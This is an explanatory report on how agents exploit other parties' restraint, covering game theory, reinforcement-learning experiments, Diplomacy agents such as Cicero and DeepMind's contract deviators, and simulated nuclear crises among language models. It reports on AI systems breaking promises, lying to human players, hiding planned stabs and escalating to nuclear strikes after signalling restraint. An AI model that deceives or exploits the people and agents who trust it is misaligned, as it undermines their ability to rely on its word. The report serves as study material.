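# When agents exploit other parties' restraint

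## What it means to exploit another party's restraint

To exploit another party's restraint is to gain an advantage that lasts only as long as that party holds back. In heavy traffic, for example, most drivers leave a safe distance to the car in front. A driver in a hurry can get home early by cutting into one gap after another, because whoever is behind will brake. The drivers behind could close up to keep that driver out, but they mostly don't, partly from prudence and partly because the rules of the road and ordinary courtesy forbid it. The driver would gain nothing by cutting in if everybody closed up.

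A program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward may learn to exploit other parties' restraint to gain money, points or time, even if nobody designed it to cheat. The terms for this behavior come from moral philosophy and game theory, and most of them predate AI.

### Restraint, norms and free-riding

An agent shows restraint when it forgoes an action it could take and would benefit from because a norm, promise or rule forbids it. A driver boxed in by lorries shows no restraint by staying in lane, and neither does one who has nothing to gain by changing lanes.

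The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines a social norm as an informal rule that governs behaviour in a group. Habit alone is not enough to make a norm, since people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to conform and believe that others think one ought to. Someone who conforms on these terms shows conditional restraint, holding back only as long as the other party does. Unconditional restraint means holding back whatever the other party does. Most of what follows depends on which kind of restraint an agent encounters.

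Norms of this kind typically arise in social dilemmas. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each party gains by defecting (taking the selfish option) but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Paying taxes and not dropping litter are examples.

Free-riding means benefiting from a norm or shared good while leaving others to sustain it. Sustaining it may require a contribution, such as a tax payment, or refraining from doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits the economist Vilfredo Pareto with a clear statement of the second case in 1916. Suppose everybody would benefit if everybody refrained from some action. If all but one refrain, the community loses very little, while the one who goes ahead, like the driver who cuts in, gains far more than their own share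 of that loss.

Even if each of the other drivers loses only a second or two, moral philosophers usually object that the free rider acts unfairly by taking "a privilege that you rely on others' not taking". In 1751 David Hume described this type of person as the "sensible knave", who is honest as a general policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be hard to argue such a person out of it. The idealized agents of game theory are all sensible knaves, and a program that maximizes reward is closer to that ideal than most people are.

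### The removal test

Throughout this report, we identify exploitation by imagining that the other party's restraint is removed and everything else stays the same. If the agent's advantage would disappear, the agent is exploiting that restraint.

"Advantage" here has to mean a lead over the party that holds back. Two drivers who both keep their distance each benefit from the other's restraint, but neither is ahead. If that counted as exploitation, every working norm would be a case of it. The definition also correctly excludes cases where a norm has collapsed. If nobody limits their catch in a fishery, the fish run out and everybody suffers, but no crew is exploiting another's restraint because no crew is holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, saying that where nobody contributes there is a free rider problem but no free-riding.

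Raw results can misstate who has the lead when the parties start from unequal positions. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. If that prisoner betrays a loyal accomplice, the betrayer serves five years and the accomplice three, so by years served the betrayer looks like the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore score each party's result from 0, for that party's own worst outcome, to 1, for its best. The betrayer scores 1 and the accomplice 0.

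In clear cases, the test easily separates exploitation from greater skill. When a chess program beats a grandmaster, the grandmaster is already trying everything the rules allow, so there is no restraint to remove. A driver who reads the traffic well and picks the faster lane would still arrive early if nobody ever yielded. Real advantages often come from both skill and other parties' restraint, and only the part that came from restraint disappears when the restraint is removed.

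Defecting out of fear is harder to tell apart, because the action can look identical. Demir and colleagues distinguish two motives in a social dilemma. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one. Fear is present when defecting against a defector pays better than being the only one to cooperate. Some games contain just one of them:

- In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is profitable only if the other swerves, so there is greed without fear.
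- In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter who expects company does best to help with the stag, so there is fear without greed, and a cooperative partner offers nothing to exploit.

The prisoner's dilemma, worked through below, contains both motives, so a single defection is little evidence of either. If two frightened players both defect, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the test finds no exploitation. If one of them defects out of fear against a partner who meant to cooperate, that player gains an advantage without intending to. An exploiter defects even when it knows its partner will cooperate, whereas a player driven only by fear would then cooperate too.

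The game of chicken also shows why the definition of restraint needs the word "because". A driver who swerves to stay alive is not following a norm. In real traffic, drivers often yield both to avoid a crash and out of respect for the right of way, and only the second motive makes yielding restraint in the strict sense.

Bluffing in poker does not exploit the other players' restraint. When a player bets heavily on a weak hand, the others fold because they think they are beaten. No norm stops them from calling the bet, so the bluff would work just as well among players with no scruples. Everyone at the table has also accepted bluffing as part of the game. By contrast, a player who peeks at a neighbour's cards exploits the neighbour's restraint, since the gain depends on the neighbour not peeking back.

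### Three routes

An agent can come to profit from restraint by unilateral violation, by sheltering or by perfidy.

Unilateral violation is breaking a norm that the other parties continue to follow. A fishing crew that goes out during an agreed closed season, while the other boats stay in harbour, has the whole stock to itself. Cutting in traffic is another example.

Sheltering means taking up a position in which the other party's restraint protects the agent. For example, when a fugitive walks into a foreign embassy, the police outside could force the door in minutes, and only a long-standing rule stops them. Sheltering involves no broken promise, and it may not breach any rule, so a penalty for rule-breaking would miss many cases.

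Perfidy means using a false signal to invite restraint and then attacking. In the law of war, it is an offence with a narrower definition. A robber who fakes a roadside breakdown and then takes the car of a motorist who stops to help is exploiting the motorist's decency. Perfidy differs from a poker bluff because the victim drops their guard to follow a norm of helping or holding fire.

### The arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma

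The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a social dilemma between two parties. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized in the 1980s. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
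|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 5 points instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperating partner, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a partner who also defects. Defecting is therefore better in either case, although two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator leads 5 to 0, but if we apply the removal test and suppose that the partner stops holding back, the two tie at 1 each.

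Most norms govern ongoing dealings, so suppose the game repeats indefinitely and the agent values each round at 0.9 times the round before. This discount factor can also represent a 90 per cent chance that there will be another round. If both parties always cooperate, the agent's payoffs are worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

If the partner's restraint is unconditional, an agent that defects in every round gets 5 each time, or 50 in all, and the partner gets nothing. Defection is the best reply to unconditional restraint in a single round, and repeating the game doesn't change that.

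Things change if the partner may hit back. Suppose that with probability q the partner is of a type that answers the first defection by defecting forever, and that otherwise it never retaliates. The agent can't tell in advance. Against the retaliating type, an exploiter gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. The expected value of exploiting is

50(1 − q) + 14q = 50 − 36q.

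Cooperating is worth 30 with either type, so exploitation is worth more when 50 − 36q is greater than 30, which means q is below 20/36, or about 0.56. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because if defecting is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile in the first round.

So a population in which half of the members would retaliate forever is still profitable to exploit. Exploitation pays when the share of retaliators is below (T − R) / (d(T − P)), where T is the payoff of defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff of mutual cooperation, P is the payoff of mutual defection and d is the discount factor. With these payoffs, the threshold never drops below one half, however patient the agent is. It rises if the agent is impatient or seldom meets the same partner twice. It reaches 1 at a discount factor of 0.5, and at lower discount factors exploitation pays even if every partner retaliates. The Stanford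 Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that people are more courteous in villages than in big cities because they meet the same people more often.

Eternal retaliation is also an unusually harsh assumption. The best-known form of conditional restraint is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, and Axelrod gave its readiness to forgive as one of the reasons. But forgiveness also lets an agent test its partner at little loss. If the retaliating type in the example plays tit-for-tat, the agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round, and see whether the partner retaliates. If the partner does, the agent goes on cooperating and earns 29.3 in total, instead of the 30 it would have earned by always cooperating. If the partner doesn't, the agent defects from then on and earns 48.2.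 On average, this probing earns more than always cooperating unless more than about 96 per cent of partners are retaliators. A tit-for-tat player never profits in this way, because it never defects first and so never finds out which partners would tolerate it.

When partners are strangers, sanctions can replace retaliation. A sanction is a penalty that one party, possibly a bystander, imposes on another for breaking a norm. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use the car horn as their example and imagine human drivers and self-driving cars honking at one another. In the arithmetic above, a sanction that reduces the defector's payoff by more than 2 per round makes exploitation unprofitable even against a partner who never retaliates. A honk penalizes a machine only if someone has built a penalty for being honked at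 into its reward.

### Why a reward-maximizing learner finds this by itself

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In current systems it is often a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperation and exploitation are properties of such policies, not of single moves, so one lane change doesn't show whether a driver is cooperative or exploitative.

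A simple learner can come to exploit a partner who always cooperates in the game above. Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, keeps a running estimate of each action's value, which combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what can follow. After enough trials, the estimate for defecting settles at 50. The estimate for cooperating settles at 48, the value of cooperating for one round and exploiting the partner afterwards. The learner therefore defects. The calculation includes no norm, no victim and no false belief that the learner tries to plant. If the partner's restraint is a fixed feature of training, the learner uses it like any other resource. In principle, even perfidy needs no plan to deceive. If some signal tends to make partners drop their guard, and the learner collects more reward after sending it, training will strengthen the signal along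 with the attack.

Common training methods build in this view of the partner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026), each learner maximized its own return and treated the other agents as part of the environment. Half of its games were against other learners and half were against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and it was not told which kind it faced. The learners learned to identify the partner from its play within a single game of 100 rounds and to adjust to it. Partway through training, they were already defecting heavily against fixed partners that did not respond as tit-for-tat would. They had learned this strategy, the probing strategy from the example above, from reward alone. The same learners ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues attribute this to each side's attempts to extort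 the other, which means pressuring an adapting partner into a lopsided deal. When they removed the fixed strategies from training, the learners fell into mutual defection.

A fixed strategy in a simulation cooperates because a programmer or a random draw set it to, not because it obeys a norm. These experiments reproduce the incentives around restraint and show how a learner responds to them. They can't show how a human partner would feel about the learner's behavior or how long that person would put up with it.

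An older experiment is useful because it left the agents' restraint free to change. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let a population of selfish Q-learners choose partners based on each candidate's last move. At first nearly all of them defected. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and defect on them, so a record of restraint marked an agent as a target. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell steeply as more agents learned to retaliate, and by episode 15,000 most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. This is close to an actual removal test, because the exploiters lost their advantage as restraint changed from unconditional to conditional. During the transition, however, the highest rewards went to agents that always cooperated and never punished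 anybody. The punishers kept the defectors in check but were less likely to be chosen in the next round, because a punishing defection looked like any other.

When agents meet at random, or in fixed pairs, the outcome is usually worse. *Learning through Probing* (2018) describes how one Q-learner profits from defecting before the others have adapted, and then the others learn to defect as well. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found that two copies of a small language model, each treating its opponent as a stationary part of the environment, also converged on mutual defection. By then the learners have used up the restraint they could have exploited in each other.

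Conditional restraint can survive among learning agents, but it seems to need help. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents to begin by cooperating, react when a partner takes advantage of them, and then try to return to cooperation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, describes researchers who gave agents a model of how their own moves would change the opponent's next policy update. Ordinary agents had defected continuously in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but these agents learned tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers. In the simulations of *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), much depended on how fast the agents learned. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates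 varied, the population passed through an unforgiving phase and then settled on a form of tit-for-tat that overlooks some defections, because some slow learners were still returning cooperation for cooperation after the fast ones had stopped.

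## Diplomacy agents that break agreements their opponents keep

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All units are equally strong, so if two players' units try to enter the same territory, neither gets in unless another unit supports one of them. Any player's unit can give that support, which makes allies almost indispensable even though only one player can win. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders simultaneously. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. Players call an attack on an ally a stab.

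Stabbing an ally in Diplomacy counts as exploitation, even though it is fair play and everyone knows the rules allow it. An ally who keeps a promise passes up moves that would have helped it because of that promise. A stab takes advantage of that restraint, unlike a bluff in poker.

### Contracts as restricted sets of moves

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured how much an agent gains by breaking its promises. They started with agents that play Diplomacy without negotiation, which had first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each agent has a policy network, which proposes moves for a given position, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from that position. The researchers froze both networks and added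 a procedure for making contracts.

A contract covers only the next turn. Let A_i be the set of all moves open to player i, where one move means a full set of orders for all of i's units. The contract names a smaller set R_i within A_i, and a set R_j for player j in the same way. Any move outside the smaller set breaks the contract. The study used two kinds:

- A peace contract forbids each side to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or to help anyone else do so.
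- A full contract leaves each side exactly one permitted move, so it fixes the orders of every unit.

An agent decides whether to offer peace by simulating the next turn many times. It first assumes there is no contract, draws every player's moves from their policy networks, and averages its estimated chance of winning. It then replaces every simulated move that would violate the peace with a permitted one and averages its estimated chance of winning again. If the second average is higher, the agent offers peace, and the contract takes effect if the other side has offered it too.

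For full contracts, there are far too many pairs of moves to check, so the agent samples promising ones. It looks for the pair with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured against what each could expect without the deal. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, favors balanced deals that the other side is likely to accept.

Kramár and colleagues called the resulting agents Baseline Negotiators. In games against silent agents, they won up to 2.49 times as often with full contracts and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. A Baseline Negotiator's restraint is unconditional, because it never makes a move that its contract forbids and has no memory of what its partners did with earlier contracts.

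### Deviators

The Simple Deviator negotiates exactly like a Baseline Negotiator, then chooses its move as if it had agreed to nothing. Its simulations let its partner make any move, so it doesn't assume the partner will keep the agreement either. Even so, it won clearly more often than the agents that kept their contracts.

The Conditional Deviator also negotiates in good form, but it takes its partner's promise into account when it chooses a move:

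1. It simulates the next turn many times, and in these simulations its partner makes only moves that the contract permits.
2. It finds its own best move among candidates drawn from its unrestricted policy.
3. It finds its best move among candidates that respect all its contracts.
4. If the unrestricted move has the higher estimated value, it plays that one. Otherwise it keeps its word.

Suppose the agent has an army guarding a supply centre against a partner's army next door. Without a contract, sending that army to capture one of the partner's centres would be risky, because the partner could take the unguarded centre. Under a peace contract, the simulated partner never does this. The agent breaks the contract because it expects the partner to keep it, which makes the attack look safe.

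The researchers tried every mix from one deviator and six negotiators to six deviators and one negotiator, running 10,000 games for each. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their agreements. This lead depends on the other players' restraint. If all seven players were Simple Deviators, no contract would constrain anybody, so they would in effect be playing the silent game and none would have an advantage. Against Baseline Negotiators, a deviator also isn't punished later, because its victims will sign a new contract on the next turn.

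### Refusing to negotiate, and sanctions

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of defender whose restraint depends on how their partners behave. Both start out as Baseline Negotiators and check after each turn whether their partners made moves that their agreements permitted. If a partner breaks an agreement even once, the defender treats that partner differently for the rest of the game.

The Binary Negotiator stops making contracts with the deviator, so it no longer restrains itself for the deviator's benefit, but it doesn't try to hurt the deviator either. This is close to the removal test, and the deviators' lead shrank sharply or disappeared. When there were few Binary Negotiators, deviators could still gain an advantage.

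The Sanctioning Agent retaliates. Before a breach, it picks the move with the highest V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. After player j breaks a contract with it, it picks the move with the highest

V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much weight the agent gives to harming the deviator. At α = 0 there is no sanction, and as α grows the agent cares less and less about winning itself. The study used α = 1. To take invented numbers, suppose that one move would leave the agent with a 20 per cent chance of winning and the deviator with 30, and another would leave them with 17 and 22. A Baseline Negotiator would choose the first. The Sanctioning Agent scores them at −10 and −5 and chooses the second, giving up 3 points of its own to take 8 from the deviator.

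*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a plain-language account of the study, describes a Sanctioning Agent as "an opponent with a grudge". When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioners. As with the threshold for retaliators in the prisoner's dilemma, how well the defence works depends on how many agents use it. It puts defenders at no disadvantage while everybody keeps their contracts, because they then play exactly like Baseline Negotiators.

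### Learning when to break a contract

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so it usually provokes sanctions early in the game. Since a Sanctioning Agent never forgives, a deviator can surprise each victim only once, and it does better to save the breach for the right moment. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which watches two quantities:

- The immediate gain, φ, is the value of its best unrestricted move minus the value of its best move within the contract.
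- The opponents' remaining strength, ψ, measures how much it has to fear from retaliation.

ψ is the smaller of two numbers. One is the winning chance of the deviator's strongest contract partner, which is low when no partner is in a position to hit back. The other is the combined winning chance of everybody except the deviator and that partner. This is low when the partner towers over the remaining players, in which case it already has every reason to work against the deviator, and a breach adds little hostility.

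The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. To find the best thresholds, the researchers tried a grid of values against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair. The best settings gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
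| Deviator's wins compared with a sanctioner's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator's 1.7 per cent edge is tiny. If every game had a single winner, the deviator would win about 14.5 games in a hundred and each sanctioner about 14.25. The deviator waits for positions in which its opponents are already weak, so the last row doesn't show that a breach raises the chance of winning to 53 per cent.

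Sanctions made the agent honest for most of the game but didn't stop it from exploiting a partner that could no longer retaliate. Human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the design of Diplomacy rewards this strategy for humans and agents alike. Their deviator could adjust only two numbers, so an agent that could retrain its whole policy against sanctioners might find a larger advantage.

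### Why the sanctioning population is only near equilibrium

A population is in equilibrium if no member could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The sanctioning population does not quite meet this condition, because a member that switched to breaking agreements at well-chosen times would win slightly more often.

If the agents kept learning, that small incentive could grow. Some sanctioners would start breaking contracts late in the game, and the others would have to punish them. To punish, an agent maximizes V_i − V_j, which means passing up moves that would be better for itself. An agent that stopped punishing could make those moves, but with fewer agents punishing, breaking a contract would become advantageous earlier and more often. Kramár and colleagues contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium.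 In Diplomacy, the threat of retaliation fades as partners weaken and the game nears its end. Bachrach and Kramár suggest extending this threat by having the same agents meet over several games or letting them build reputations.

### Diplodocus and the customs of human players

The DeepMind agents kept contracts because they were programmed to. Human players have their own reasons for holding back. In the same year, Meta tested an agent called Diplodocus against human players in the silent version of Diplomacy, where players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

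Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the agent to plan as though every player wants to win but pays a penalty for departing from normal human play. A player's score for a policy is

u − λD,

where u is the expected reward, D is the distance between the policy and one trained to imitate human games, and λ is the size of the penalty. After the first turn, Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001. In other words, it expects most opponents to stick to human habits more closely than it does. The Conditional Deviator made a similar assumption about contracts.

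In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, compared with about 14 for an even split among seven players. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games, although the margins of error were too wide to show that they beat the best humans. DORA, an agent that had learned only by playing against itself, averaged 13 per cent. An expert who reviewed its games wrote that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, and that as Turkey it kept expecting Russia not to attack. An agent needs a fairly accurate model of people to profit from their restraint, and DORA relied on restraint that its opponents didn't have.

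In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's next agent, recalls a game against Diplodocus. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players of the silent game often regard as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, which had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

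This was much like perfidy for the victim, but the signal may not have been false when Diplodocus sent it. The agent looks only one turn ahead, and an expert who reviewed the tournament thought that one version reassessed its alliances every turn. Diplodocus may have preferred the support orders until Austria's weakness made an attack worth more.

Other customs Diplodocus broke had more to do with prudence than with restraint. As Germany, it built a navy and left its western border open to France, a gamble that experienced players learn to avoid. Most French players didn't attack because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. The plan depended on France holding back, but France did so because it misjudged the threat, not because it was following a norm. Diplodocus also didn't stab its allies at every opportunity. One expert praised it for letting weak allies survive when it could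 easily have attacked them, and all three experts chose one of its two versions as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know they were playing a program. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, more than double its opponents' 12.4. Its builders say they achieved this while controlling its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

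Cicero has a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. Each message is based on the moves Cicero plans to make at that moment, and a filter removes many of the messages that contradict the plan. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. The planner gives some weight to moves that are consistent with the conversation, but it can still break a promise that matched the plan when Cicero sent it.

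Another filter blocks messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by warning a victim of an attack. Zijlstra reports that once Cicero had decided to stab a player, all its honest draft messages to that player failed the filter, so it went silent. If it had merely annoyed a partner, it would often apologize on the next turn for not having seen the partner's message in time. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly. The excuse probably came from the human games in the training data, where players often say this after a silence. Using it let Cicero profit from its partners' readiness to forgive, which a Sanctioning Agent lacks.

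In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts and rejected the claim that Cicero was honest. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain the false promise, because Cicero had already made the deal with Germany. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to betray it first. It also explained a ten-minute server failure by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

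These transcripts refute one team member's statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". They don't show how often it deceived people, so we can't tell from them whether it was "largely honest". The LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero* objects that the builders' paper mentioned no misbehavior. The paper did concede that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans, but treated them as errors.

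The best evidence on how often Diplomacy agents break agreements comes from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 24 games in which people knew that bots were playing, and Cicero won 20 of them. A program compared the moves that players promised in their messages with the orders they gave. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5 per cent of messages between humans. Yet people suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other humans.

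So Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did, yet they trusted it less. The evidence for the lower rate is shaky, because only about half of the flagged messages were real breaches, and the program that flagged them couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance or deceptions that built up over a long conversation, like the one against England. A low rate can also hide serious breaches, since the Learned Deviator broke only about 0.2 per cent of its peace contracts but did so where it mattered most.

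Human players also exploited Cicero in the same games. They marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, but only 45 of about 2,280 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' belief that Cicero didn't hold grudges.

### Promises between language models

Researchers built all of these agents specifically for Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked these models' promises over eight games per model, with another model as judge. The models most often broke promises to support a partner or join an attack. Kimi-K2 had the highest betrayal rate and Gemini-2.5-Flash the lowest, and the rates had no clear relation to model size.

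In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value network to help detect lies in Diplomacy by judging whether a proposal is too good to be true. They calculated how much the recipient would gain if the proposal were honest, how much the recipient would lose if it were not, and how much better the proposer would do if the recipient went along. The last figure resembles the removal test, since it compares the proposer's prospects with and without the other side's cooperation. Using these figures and the text of the message, their classifier detected human lies with 95 per cent precision, compared with about 15 per cent for a method that used only a language model.

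Simpler games make it easier to see when a model breaks its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models publicly announce a move and then privately choose one in six one-shot games. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of the models did so without saying they knew they were breaking a promise. Some departures helped the other players, so the figure does not measure how often the models exploited them.

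*When Agents Lie* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, had three models play ten-round games and write down a private plan before each announcement. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding. When the two kinds played together, a payoff gap opened in the first round and lasted through all ten, similar to the gap between deviators and Baseline Negotiators.

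## Language models that escalate against a restrained rival in simulated nuclear crises

Language models also announce one move and make another in longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline, and its rivals benefited. In the games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end, several times while its rivals still expected restraint.

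### How the crisis game works

On each turn, a model picks one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gives each action a number, which the models don't see. These are the ones that matter most here:

- 80: a full conventional assault
- 100: all-out conventional war
- 125: an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration
- 450: a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
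- 725: several tactical nuclear strikes
- 850: a threat to destroy the enemy's major cities
- 1000: strategic nuclear war, which carries out that threat

Before choosing an action, the model assesses its rival's credibility and forecasts the rival's next action. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately picks an action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides move simultaneously. Afterwards, each can see how the other's signals and actions compared over the last five turns, and major betrayals stay on the record for longer.

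The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright. A model that always stays a little below its rival on the escalation ladder therefore steadily loses territory. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

### Restraint as a weakness

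GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. It mostly signalled restraint and acted accordingly. When it threatened more, it seldom followed through. In one game, Claude launched a tactical nuclear strike on turn 13 while GPT-5.2 was still at 125, warning that it would respond to nuclear use with "appropriate measures". Claude, which wrote that its rival consistently backed down, kept up the pressure and won by knockout.

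If not using nuclear weapons is a norm, this is a unilateral violation of it. GPT-5.2's restraint was also almost unconditional, because losing territory did little to change it. On turn 10 of another game, it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but kept holding back. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side escalated above 125 in 40 turns and neither won outright. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7.

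Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters' preferences shape a model's answers, but he admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Some of its apparent restraint may also have been prudence. In the game against itself, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that a rival with larger conventional forces could better absorb losses if the fighting spread.

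The deadline games come close to a removal test, because GPT-5.2 stopped holding back while Claude played much as before:

| | Open-ended wins and losses | Deadline wins and losses | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Claude's record against GPT-5.2 went from 3–0 in open-ended games to 0–3 in games with a deadline. This suggests that much of its earlier lead came from GPT-5.2's restraint rather than better play. But Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power between states. The deadline games were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, an expected first strike and the survival of a regime,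 and some of their prompts described defeat as the end of the nation.

### Claude's signals

Claude's signals were most reliable when little was at stake. Below 200 on the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60 per cent did. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high. Claude's rivals could see the mismatches in their records, but they didn't adapt.

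Part of this pattern may come from how Payne measures it. He generally counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Low on the ladder, 50 points cover several steps, so a model can signal a border probe (50) and launch all-out conventional war (100), and the action still counts as a match. Between 200 and 950, neighbouring steps are at least 75 points apart, so going one step further than signalled counts as a mismatch. The difference between the models is more reliable, since all three used the same ladder. On average, Claude's actions were 27 points above its signals and GPT-5.2's were 8 points below.

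It is also unclear whether these signals could mislead a rival in time to affect its action that turn. One passage of the paper says they let the two sides communicate within a turn, but the step-by-step account has each side see the other's signal only after both have acted. If the step-by-step account is right, Claude couldn't use a mild signal to make its rival less cautious on the same turn, as in perfidy, and could only influence what the rival expected later.

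### Restraint as a weapon

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games, and its reputation helped in some of them. In one of these, the two sides competed for mineral deposits that would go to whoever held more territory on turn 15. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had signalled and carried out a full conventional assault (80) on each of the previous five turns, and predicted another. GPT-5.2, which was behind, wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then made a tactical nuclear strike (450) and won.

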